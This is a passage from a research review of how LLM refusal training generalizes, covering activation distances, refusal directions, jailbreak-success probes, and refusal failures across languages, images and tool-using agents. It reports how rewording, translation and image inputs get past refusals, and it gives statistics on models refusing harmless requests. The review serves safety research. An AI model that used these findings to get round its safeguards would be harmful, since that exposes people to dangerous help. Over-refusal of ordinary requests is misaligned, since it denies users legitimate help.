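| Second rewrite | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Third rewrite | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

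Under both training methods, refusals became less common as requests got further from the training data. But the first rewrite, which changed the words and kept the content, lowered the refusal rate after training by less than one percentage point. The rate fell more when rewriting removed some of the content. Refusal training apparently generalized more by similarity of meaning than by similarity of wording.

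Llama 2 refused fewer of the distant requests even before this training, so the training doesn't explain all of its decline. At α = 0.2, training raised Llama 2's refusal rate by 45, 50, 47 and 29 percentage points, from the top row to the bottom, and Llama 3's by 68, 67, 61 and 43. The increase was smallest for the most distant requests in both models, but the rows aren't evenly spaced in distance, so the drop in the last row doesn't necessarily mean that the effect of training weakens suddenly.

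The experiment measures how far refusal spreads and not how far the recognition of harm spreads. Every request in the table is supposed to be harmless, so a model that had learned to recognise harm perfectly would score 0% in every row. A harmful request as far from the training data as the third rewrite would still contain something harmful, and the model might refuse it for that reason. (GPT-4o may also have left traces of harmful intent in some requests, and the study counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.)

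After training Llama 2 with α = 1, Xue and colleagues also gave it ordinary user questions from a collection called Koala and compared its activations with those for the harmless fragments of the training requests. The questions it refused were closer to their nearest 5 to 20 fragments than the questions it answered were. This fits the distance hypothesis, but they appear to have taken the activations from the fine-tuned model, which refused 95% of the fragments. A refused question and a refused fragment might therefore have similar activations partly because the model was about to refuse both.

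In their most direct test of cause and effect, they varied how close the benign training examples were to the harmful ones. Llama 3 refused 21% of the Koala questions when it was trained to give helpful answers to the harmless fragments themselves, and 55% and 60% when the second or third rewrites were used instead. The harmful compliance rate was 8% with the fragments, and 3.5% and 4.2% with the rewrites. So helpful examples close to the harmful ones reduced the spread of refusal but increased harmful compliance.

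*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a similar spread in other models. Safety training raised the refusal rate above 20% for harmless prompts that sound toxic. In the early and middle stages of training, normal prompts also had about a 10% chance of being refused. The paper attributes this spread to how similarly the model processes the prompts. By its measure, the toxic-sounding prompts stayed highly similar to the truly toxic ones throughout training.

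### Shared words

No published study appears to have compared refusals of harmful requests with purely lexical distance from known training examples. The closest study concerns harmless prompts. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) collected about 10,000 prompts, made up of seeds and their paraphrases, and measured how many characters each paraphrase shared with its seed and how often Mistral 7B wrongly refused the prompts. Among low-risk paraphrases close in meaning to the seed, the model refused 4.2% of those with high overlap (about 32 of 762) and 6.4% of those with low overlap (about 11 of 171), a gap small enough to be chance. The study also measured distance from harmless seeds, not from refusal training data, so its result is only weak evidence against lexical distance as a predictor of where refusals fail.

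A bigger problem for word overlap is that it counts every word equally, while some words affect refusals far more than others. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. On harmful prompts that the models had answered, adding one harm-related word unrelated to the request raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. On harmless prompts that the models had refused, replacing one sensitive word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points, though both replacements move the prompt about the same lexical distance.

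Zhang and colleagues found that similar replacements in harmful prompts cut refusals by 8 to 23 points, but the harmfulness score of the answers rose by no more than 0.04. Most of the lost refusals therefore didn't lead to seriously harmful answers. They also point out that none of their experiments shows that safety training created these sensitivities.

Sensitive words can make a model refuse a request almost regardless of its meaning. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a test of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after standard reinforcement learning for safety. The model refused 98.7% of 150 harmful prompts and 94.7% of 150 harmless prompts that kept the same sensitive words. After training with a different method, designed to break the association between these words and refusal, it refused 98.0% of the harmful prompts and only 32.7% of the harmless ones. So refusal training doesn't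 have to make a model rely this heavily on sensitive words.

The reverse test, whether models still refuse harmful prompts that lack alarming words, gives a more reassuring result in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. One model refused every harmful prompt, with or without such words. A second, less strict model refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless prompts with alarming words. The prompts came from existing test sets and weren't matched pairs, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the results suggest that a model can react to alarming words without depending on them to detect harm. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports a much larger effect across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro. On one test set, average compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 88% after rewrites removed overt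 wording. Those rewrites also changed the setting of the requests, so the effect isn't due only to the missing words.

One experiment traces the effect of particular words to known training data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned five copies of the base Llama 3.1 8B model on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe answers, one copy for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each copy's training data, the roughly 51 safe answers to requests containing the chosen word opened with a stock refusal, while the other safe answers explained the danger without one. Kim and Kim then asked each copy 50 harmless questions for each of the five words.

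Every version answered fewer harmless questions containing its own keyword than the other four versions did, by an average of 6 to 17 percentage points. The effect was smallest for "money", at 6 points, or three questions out of 50. Compliance with those questions fell by 24 points in the "money" version, compared with a model that had learned no stock refusals, but it also fell by 18 points in the other four. The effects for "shoot", "steal" and "drug" were more convincing, at 13 points or more. The training requests and explanations were the same throughout, so the placement of the stock refusals must have caused most of the difference.

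A second comparison by Kim and Kim shows a limit of any distance measure based only on the requests. They trained one copy of the model on answers with a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and another on the explanations alone. Both copies gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests in one standard test set, though on another the rates were 2% and 6%. But the first copy answered only 39% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while the second answered 71%. Both copies were trained on the same requests, so each test question was equally far from the training requests for both, whether measured by words or by embeddings.

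## Distance in the model's own activations

Word overlap and text embeddings put a prompt at the same distance from the training data whichever model is under test. They therefore can't explain why models with identical safety training fail on different prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, made up of three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Between two copies of the same base model, these failure rates correlated at 0.984 across prompts. Between models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was only 0.811. (The automated judge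 missed many refusals, but hand-labelled answers from four of the models showed a similar gap.)

Any score based only on the prompts and the safety data would rank the prompts identically for models from all three runs. Its correlation with the failure rates, averaged over many such runs, can't exceed √0.811, or about 0.90. Text distance could therefore still predict the failure rates well, but only a measurement inside each model could account for the remaining variation.

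### Why activations might predict better

A layer of a language model multiplies the activations it receives by a matrix of weights, W. Suppose the model takes one training step on a refusal example, and a₀ is the vector of activations that enters the layer for that example. The step changes the weights by

ΔW = −η · g · a₀ᵀ

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a new prompt with activations a, the layer's output therefore changes by

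ΔW · a = −η · g · (a₀ · a)

The last factor is the dot product of the two activation vectors. A new prompt gets the full change if its activation vector is the same as the training prompt's, and no change if its vector is at right angles to it, whatever words the prompts share.

Real training takes many steps in many layers, and each step changes the activations that later layers receive, so the calculation is only a rough guide. It still gives a reason to test whether the distance between activations before training predicts how far refusal training generalizes.

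A toy experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) supports the idea. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on geometric statements about cities, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned them on a new task about angles. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on combinations of cities not covered in fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park trained two of the low-accuracy models to imitate the activations of a high-accuracy one, before and during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. It stayed at about 7% when they trained the models to imitate its outputs instead.

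So activations from pretraining can determine how fine-tuning generalizes, at least in a task much simpler than refusal. But models with unsuitable activations still learned the fine-tuning examples by changing those activations, so distances measured before fine-tuning may become less relevant as it goes on.

### Activations before and after refusal training

Researchers often take activations from the model after its safety training, as Xue and colleagues appear to have done. A distance computed from those activations may reflect the decision to refuse rather than predict it.

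For example, suppose a training request and two test requests have activation vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Both test requests are at a cosine distance of 1 from the training request. Refusal training then adds the same vector to the activations of every request the model has learned to refuse, including the training request and one test request. This vector has length 2 and is at right angles to the other three. The distance between the training request and the refused test request falls to 0.2, while the other test request, which the model still answers, stays at a distance of 1. Distance from the training request therefore separates the two test requests in the trained model, but not in the model before refusal training.

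Real models seem to acquire a component of this kind. Subtracting the average activation on requests a model answers from the average on requests it refuses gives a "refusal direction", and removing this direction from the activations can stop the model from refusing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed the direction from the same prompts in OLMo 3 7B before and after post-training. The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.155. A matched random baseline rarely exceeded 0.070, so the similarity is more than chance would explain, but it is low enough to mean that post-training built most of the refusal direction. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so pretraining wasn't gradually producing the direction.

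*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports a compatible result in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Training on the first token of refusals changed the model's activations, and those changes explained the refusal direction.

A base model's activations still carry information about harm. Probes that Lee and colleagues trained on base models could usually distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The distance between a new request and the training requests in a base model can therefore reflect whether the new request is also harmful, while reflecting little of the later decision to refuse.

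In a trained model, how much refusal affects the distance between activations depends on the layer and the position in the text. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing activations along a harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In those layers, two equally harmful prompts could be far apart because the model is about to refuse only one of them.

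Researchers can use activations from before refusal training to test whether it generalizes by similarity, and a developer could use them to choose training examples. Activations from after training may be better for a monitor that stops a harmful answer before the model writes it, but the monitor's accuracy isn't evidence about generalization from the training data. The same caution applies to the finding in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) that trained-model activations were better than text embeddings at predicting when another fine-tuned behaviour returns (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.67 in one model, at the layer that correlated best).

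Computing both distances on the same prompts would help separate the explanations. If distance predicts refusal only in the trained model's activations, training probably put the refusal decision there.

### Wang's test of distance from known examples

Wang designed the most direct test of internal distance. It uses 47 known training prompts and 2,999 test prompts, all from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts.

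Wang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. He reduced the number of dimensions in each model's vectors before computing distances, and used a larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B, to judge the answers. He presented the design at a seminar in May 2026 but does not seem to have published a paper with the results.

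With 2,999 test prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a rank correlation beyond about ±0.04, so even a weak relationship should be detectable. If Wang sorted the prompts into ten equal bins by distance, he could estimate each bin's failure rate to within about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to begin testing a forecast.

A correlation would be harder to interpret because the models had already had some refusal training. Even their activations from before Wang's fine-tuning may reflect a decision about whether to refuse, so a test prompt could be close to the 47 examples partly because the model already treated them all the same way. A control using an untrained model would remove much of this problem.

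The method of dimension reduction could also greatly affect the distance. A common method keeps the directions in which activations vary most, but Reblitz-Richardson found that the trained refusal direction in OLMo 3 was among those with the least variance, so this method might discard it. Discarding it would make the distance less influenced by the model's existing decisions, but might also remove useful information about harm. The experiment also can't show whether distance ranks other types of shift, such as translation or image input, because every prompt comes from one collection of jailbreaks.

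### How refusal training separates harmful requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) directly examined how safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the material to perform it on. The combination determines whether the input is unsafe, just as asking a model to design a bomb is unsafe but asking it to design a cycle is not. They trained a small model to perform the tasks, then fine-tuned it to output a null token, to represent a refusal, whenever an input was unsafe.

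They subtracted the old weights from the new ones and examined the difference, ΔW, mainly in the model's last two blocks of layers. ΔW had a large effect on the activations of unsafe inputs and almost none on those of safe inputs. Its effect was also mostly in directions that the original weights couldn't produce, so unsafe inputs ended up in a cluster of their own. To measure the separation, they used

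τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_safe‖

where a(x) is the activation vector for input x, and μ_unsafe and μ_safe are the average activations for the two kinds of input. τ compares two centroid distances. It is negative when an input is closer to the unsafe average and positive when it is closer to the safe one. Safe and unsafe instructions formed similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

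Jain and colleagues then scaled ΔW up and down. A larger ΔW pushed the clusters further apart. Applying more than the full change made the model trained by supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance on safe inputs. This is good evidence that ΔW produces the refusals, at least in the artificial setup.

ΔW had little effect on successful jailbreaks. Their activations resembled those of safe inputs, so the model carried out the task. One type of attack replaced a task's usual token with another that had the same function but never appeared in the safety data. This is the artificial counterpart of translating a request into a language that refusal training didn't cover. ΔW's small effect on jailbreaks fits the calculation for a single training step, in which ΔW has no effect on activations at right angles to those of the training example.

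Part of this finding is true almost by definition. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, using activations from the trained model. If an attack succeeds, ΔW has failed to change the model's answer, so it isn't surprising that the attack's activations fall among those of safe inputs. Comparing attack types is more informative. Against one version of the model, their success rates ranged from 31.5% to 97.2%, and the more successful types had activations closer to those of safe inputs. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found something similar in ordinary chat models, most of which represented successful jailbreaks as less harmful by the end of the instruction.

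As in the study of vulnerable code, closeness to safe examples may therefore matter as much as distance from harmful ones.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

If all successful jailbreaks produced the same internal pattern, a probe trained on some kinds of jailbreak should also predict whether other kinds succeed. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts and 35 attack methods. They trained probes on each of five open models to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model responded.

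When the training and test prompts came from the same mix of methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Guessing would have given 50%. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes for Ministral 8B, which had less safety training than the other models, were consistently more accurate.

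Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the model. The probes may also have learned to recognise the methods. Half the methods succeeded against Ministral no more than 26% of the time, while the best succeeded over 90%, so identifying the method would be enough to predict many outcomes. This wouldn't help with a method the probe wasn't trained on. On either explanation, a probe's accuracy on known jailbreaks is a poor guide to its accuracy on new kinds.

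A measure of how unusual a prompt's activations are might transfer better, because it doesn't need successful attacks as training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a list of active "concepts". The study ran 9,938 WildJailbreak prompts through Llama 3.1 8B. Successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 concepts from a chosen set of 100, and failed prompts activated an average of 5.3.

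Those 100 concepts were chosen for their correlation with success, so some gap was inevitable. Successful prompts also activated more concepts overall, which is better evidence that unusual activations accompany refusal failures. But the autoencoder learned its concepts from ordinary chat conversations, so the count measures distance from ordinary chat, not from the refusal examples.

Different measures of unusual activations also don't necessarily agree. In a small model given text with typing errors, a score combining concept activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation between −0.09 and 0.09.

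### Harm scores and successful attacks

Researchers usually validate internal safety scores by checking that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a score also identifies the attacks that work. Their method, Active Attention Probing, inserts three learned vectors at a fixed position before the user's text and records how much weight the model gives them at the end of the prompt. A classifier trained on harmful and safe prompts turns these weights into a harm score. Because the position is fixed, a jailbreak can change what the prompt contains but not where the measurement happens.

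Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, wrote each one both plainly and inside a jailbreak template, and collected Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The templates raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 27%. The table shows how often the first member of a randomly chosen pair had the higher harm score.

| Pair | First member scored higher |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful request and plain harmless request | 94% |
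| Harmful request in a template and harmless request in a template | 80% |
| Successful attack and failed attack, both in templates | 22% |

The score still detected harmful requests fairly well, but it usually gave successful attacks lower scores than failed ones. When Luo and colleagues set a threshold that blocked about 5% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway, but only four of the 27 that succeeded without it.

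The reversal makes sense if the model refuses partly because it represents a request as harmful. It would then be most likely to answer the harmful requests that it represents as less harmful, as in the 2024 studies. If one already knows that a request is harmful, a low score could therefore be a useful warning, and reversing the score would rank successes above failures 78% of the time. But this doesn't work on Mistral, which already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests. Its own score ranked successes above failures 47% of the time, close to chance.

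The harm score used only some of the information about success in the model's internal measurements. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict outcomes from the same measurements, and it ranked successful attacks above failed ones 93% of the time. It did so 87.5% of the time on a family of templates left out of its training and 72.5% of the time on WildJailbreak prompts. It transferred better than Kirch and colleagues found in their study, perhaps because the five template families were more alike than Kirch's 35 attack methods.

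The results for Llama on the 100 harmful requests in templates rest on 27 successful attacks, of which a second automated judge counted only 14. Under the second judge, the harm score's result stayed at 22%, while the outcome classifier's fell from 93% to 88%. The classifier also used a model that had already been safety-trained, so it may have detected that the model was going to comply. Its result shows that information about failure is available before the model answers, but not that this information comes from distance from the refusal examples.

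### Detecting harmful prompts by their distance from safe text

*Trust The Typical* instead uses distance to flag harmful prompts before a model receives them. The system learns what ordinary requests look like from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three text-embedding models convert each new prompt into vectors, and the system flags the prompt if its position among its nearest neighbours is unusual. The system therefore measures distance from safe prompts rather than refusal examples, and it doesn't use the activations of the model that will answer.

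In its own tests, the detector wrongly flags 2.0% of safe prompts at a threshold that catches 95% of the offensive posts in one test set, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. Some of that success may come from differences in style, because the safe examples are mostly instructions to an assistant and the offensive ones are social media posts.

Luo and colleagues showed that such differences can mislead. Their score separated harmful from harmless prompts 85% to 89% of the time when they encoded only the harmful prompts in an unusual format, but did no better than chance when they encoded both kinds. Style is unlikely to explain all of the results in *Trust The Typical*, though, because the system also cut false alarms by 75% on harmless requests that sound harmful.

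Even a perfect detector of harm wouldn't predict where refusal training fails, because it would flag both the original request about the neighbour's shed, which the model refuses, and a jailbreak that gets a full answer. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, was good at recognising harmful prompts but ranked successful attacks above failed ones only 51% of the time.

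The protection a detector adds depends on whether the model would refuse the harmful prompts it misses. If the detector misses 5% of harmful prompts and the model would have refused all of those, the misses do no damage. If the missed prompts are the ones the model answers, the detector could catch 95% of harmful prompts and still prevent almost no harmful answers. The tests in *Trust The Typical* label prompts as safe or harmful but don't record how any model answers them, so they can't distinguish these cases.

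## Gaps between languages and between text and images

In comparisons between languages, each data point is usually a whole language. In comparisons between vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, it is a whole model. The correlations can therefore be used to rank languages or models by risk, but not individual requests.

These correlations also rest on very few points. To pass the usual 5% significance test, a Pearson correlation has to exceed about 0.48 with 17 points and about 0.88 with five. Related languages also aren't independent data points. Spanish, Italian and Portuguese share an ancestor, a script and much of their vocabulary, so together they provide less evidence than three unrelated languages would.

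### Detoxification in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models to avoid toxic text, using preference learning on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

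Continuing a text without insults is a different task from refusing a request. Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier studies in which training to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly to other languages. Their own study is relevant because they also tried to predict how well training would transfer.

They measured closeness to English by bilingual sentence retrieval. For Spanish, it works as follows:

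1. Run 200 prompts through the model in both languages.
2. At one layer, represent each prompt as a vector of activations.
3. For each Spanish prompt, find the English prompt with the most similar vector.
4. Count a success if that prompt is its translation. Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.
5. Repeat this at every layer and average the success rates.

If the activations mostly reflected a text's language, the Spanish prompts would cluster together and match English prompts almost at random. A high success rate means the model arranges the prompts by meaning in much the same way in both languages.

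Retrieval can find every prompt's translation even when the two are far apart. Suppose each Spanish prompt's vector equals its English translation's vector plus a constant vector c, which marks the text as Spanish and is at right angles to all the English vectors. If c is long, every Spanish prompt is far from its translation. But c adds the same amount to the Spanish prompt's squared distance from every English prompt, so the translation is still the nearest.

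Such an offset wouldn't block the effect of training either. In the calculation for a single training step, the effect of an English example with activations a₀ on a new prompt depends on the dot product of a₀ and the new prompt's activations. For the Spanish prompt, this is a₀ · (a + c), which equals a₀ · a because the offset c is at right angles to a₀. Retrieval accuracy could therefore predict transfer better than ordinary distance.

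In mGPT, toxicity fell by a larger percentage in languages with higher retrieval accuracy. The correlation across 17 languages was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.90. The correlations for three other models were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.78. Li, Yong and Bach scored toxicity on the most toxic of the 25 continuations. They measured the fall from each model's toxicity before training, so the correlations don't merely reflect which languages were more toxic to begin with.

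Still, much of the correlation may come from the difference between two groups of languages. Seven Romance and Germanic languages had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls, and mGPT's pretraining data also contained the least text in those four. How closely a language is related to English, or how much pretraining text it had, could explain both the retrieval accuracy and the transfer.

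A separate experiment gives better evidence that the languages share a mechanism. Li, Yong and Bach identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that promoted toxic words, often in several languages. Suppressing those neurons without further training lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

### One refusal direction for many languages

Refusal itself seems to follow a similar pattern in small open models. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages. In languages with less available training text, harmful compliance tended to be higher, and the angle between the language's representation of harm and that of English tended to be larger. Because both vary with the amount of text, the pattern doesn't show that the angle causes the compliance.

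In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported that a refusal direction computed in one language also controlled refusal in others. Of their 14 languages, only Yoruba was clearly low-resource, with little text and few tools for building language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on Qwen2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

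The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. Separation is a silhouette score, which is near 1 when harmful and harmless prompts form tight, distinct clusters in the activations and near 0 when the clusters overlap. The last column gives the share not refused after Ivanova added the English refusal direction to the activations.

| Language | Not refused | Separation | Not refused, English direction added |
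|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

The rank correlation between the first two columns of figures is −0.9, with only Bashkir and Tajik out of order. Five languages in random order would match at least this well one time in 24. The separation scores also come from the trained model, at the layer Ivanova used to compute the refusal direction, so good separation may partly reflect the decision to refuse. Not every answer in the table was harmful. In Belarusian, the harmful compliance rate was about 16%.

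The last column suggests that the model can refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but that harmful requests in those languages often don't trigger refusal. Ifebi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the languages in their study. Adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so it isn't a remedy.

Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik worked less well. To compare languages with different starting rates, Ivanova calculated

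Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

where c is the share of harmful requests not refused, before and after removing a direction from the activations. Δ is 1 if removal eliminates every remaining refusal and 0 if it has no effect. Ivanova concludes that neither language's direction reliably affects refusal in any language tested. That seems too strong for Tajik. Removing its direction raised the share not refused from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, which gives Δ values of 0.30 and 0.63.

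The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, but aligned with it more closely several layers later. A comparison at a single layer can therefore make two languages look less related than they are.

This limits what one can conclude from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. For Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, they subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones, then calculated how much of the corresponding English difference each result retained. At layer 16, the figure was below 10% for 11 of the 12 pairs of language and model in their main results, and negative for six. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

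Oppong and colleagues analysed activations, not answers, so they didn't test whether a low figure predicts harmful compliance. The one high figure is also hard to reconcile with Ifebi and colleagues' results. All three of their models, including a Llama model, separated harmful from harmless prompts worse in Swahili than is usual for a language with its resources.

### Refusal centroid drift

Low-resource languages have also produced a measure that sounds like an internal distance but isn't one. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, defines the "refusal centroid drift" of a language L as

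RCD(L) = 1 − R_L / R_EN

where R_L is the model's refusal rate in that language and R_EN is its refusal rate in English. If a model refuses 80% of requests in English and 40% in another language, the drift is 0.5.

The formula calculates drift from refusal rates, without using words, embeddings or activations, so for a given model the correlation between drift and refusal rate across languages must be exactly −1. Drift can describe how many refusals a model has lost, but it can't predict or explain the loss. Faruna acknowledges that it doesn't measure the geometry of the model's representations. To test the underlying idea, a researcher could measure the distance between average activations on English and Igala requests before looking at the answers.

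The refusal rates themselves are rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna used 14 prompts per language, so each is worth 7 percentage points and neighbouring languages differ by only one or two prompts. (The published drift values, from 0.35 to 0.55, are plain differences from the English rate. The formula gives 0.39 to 0.61.)

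The English requests were blunt, while many of those in other languages were framed as fiction, history or folklore, so the comparison mixes a change of language with a change of framing. The scoring also relied on English refusal phrases, so it could count a refusal written in Igala as compliance.

### Misuse of agents in seven languages

Larger and newer models don't show the same pattern. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 44 harmful scenarios in English and six other languages. An automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each version of a scenario, and the team recorded which attempt succeeded first.

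They compared languages by hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones have failed. The ratio divides the hazard in one language by the hazard in English for the same scenario, so a value above 1 means that the agent gives in sooner than it does in English. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
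|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Thirteen of the 18 intervals include 1, three lie above it, and two lie below. For Gemini 3 Flash, French was clearly riskier than English, but Telugu, which is much further from English, was not. This is good evidence against a simple rule that misuse rises with distance from English. It's weaker evidence that language makes no difference, because many of the intervals are wide. For example, GPT-5.1's hazard in Hindi could be nearly twice its hazard in English.

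Qwen3-Next's low ratios don't necessarily mean better refusals. Talokar and colleagues found that it often made mistakes with tools in other languages, so it took harmful actions that didn't achieve the attacker's goal. General ability doesn't seem to explain the overall result, though, since the three agents scored between 70% and 79% on harmless tasks in every language.

Several differences could explain why this study's results differ from Ivanova's. Hindi and Urdu have far more speakers and text than Bashkir. The developers of the newer agents may also have trained them to refuse in many languages, in which case a Hindi request may not be far from their safety data. Finally, the attacker was already effective in English, where Qwen3-Next scored 73% for how fully it carried out the harmful tasks, so switching languages had less room to raise that score.

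### Images as a shift away from text

A typical vision-language model has an encoder that turns an image into vectors and a small adapter that converts them into a form the language model can process. If the language model's refusal training used only text, any image input falls outside that training data.

In older models, adding an image was enough to undo much of their refusal training. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave LLaVA 1.5 7B harmful written requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of them when they came with harmless images, 57% with a blank image and 2% with no image. The activations for prompts with and without images formed separate clusters, and moving the activations for prompts with images towards the text-only cluster cut the unsafe rate to about 3%.

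Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, asked whether models with a larger gap between images and text are less safe. They measured the gap with the Modality Integration Rate. At each layer, this takes the vectors for image tokens and text tokens, rescales them so that the text vectors have an average length of 1, and removes outliers. It then compares the means (μ) and covariance matrices (C) of the two sets, adds up the results over all layers and takes the logarithm:

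MIR = log Σ [ ‖μ_image − μ_text‖² + Tr(C_image + C_text − 2(C_image C_text)^½) ]

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term is large when the average positions of images and text are far apart, and the second is large when images and text are spread out differently. The measure compares images with text in general, which stands in for the refusal examples.

The gap correlated at 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers. When Yang and colleagues measured the gap before the models learned to follow instructions about images, the correlation was 0.78. Both correlations are high, but they come from only a few models. The paper refers to five models, names four and lists gap values for six versions. If there were five data points, the 95% interval around 0.71 would run from about −0.46 to 0.98. Some versions also share the same pretraining, so they aren't independent.

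### What happened when the gap shrank

A correlation across models can't isolate the effect of the gap, because the models also differ in other ways, such as size and training data. Researchers can instead change the gap in one model while keeping its language model and training data the same. If safety then improves, differences between models can't explain the improvement.

Yang and colleagues trained new adapters with an added penalty on the average squared distance between the vectors of each image and those of its caption. For their main model, a version of LLaVA 1.5 7B, the average unsafe rate over seven tests fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The rate without images was 12.4%, so the penalty removed about 15% of the increase in unsafe answers that came with images.

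The benefit varied widely. The unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0% on a test that paired harmful requests with related photographs, but only from 59.0% to 58.8% on one that put harmful text inside the image. Two other models improved more on average, by 9 and 24 percentage points, though one of them produced meaningful answers on only three of the tests.

This is better evidence for a causal effect than the correlations, but the penalty may have changed more than the gap. The main model's score for reading text in images fell from 58.2 to 55.6, and its average over ten tests of general ability fell from 49.6 to 48.5. A model that takes in less from an image may also be less affected by it. When Yang and colleagues applied the penalty to the first three layers or the last layer instead of the input, the unsafe rate on one test rose slightly.

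### Newer vision-language models

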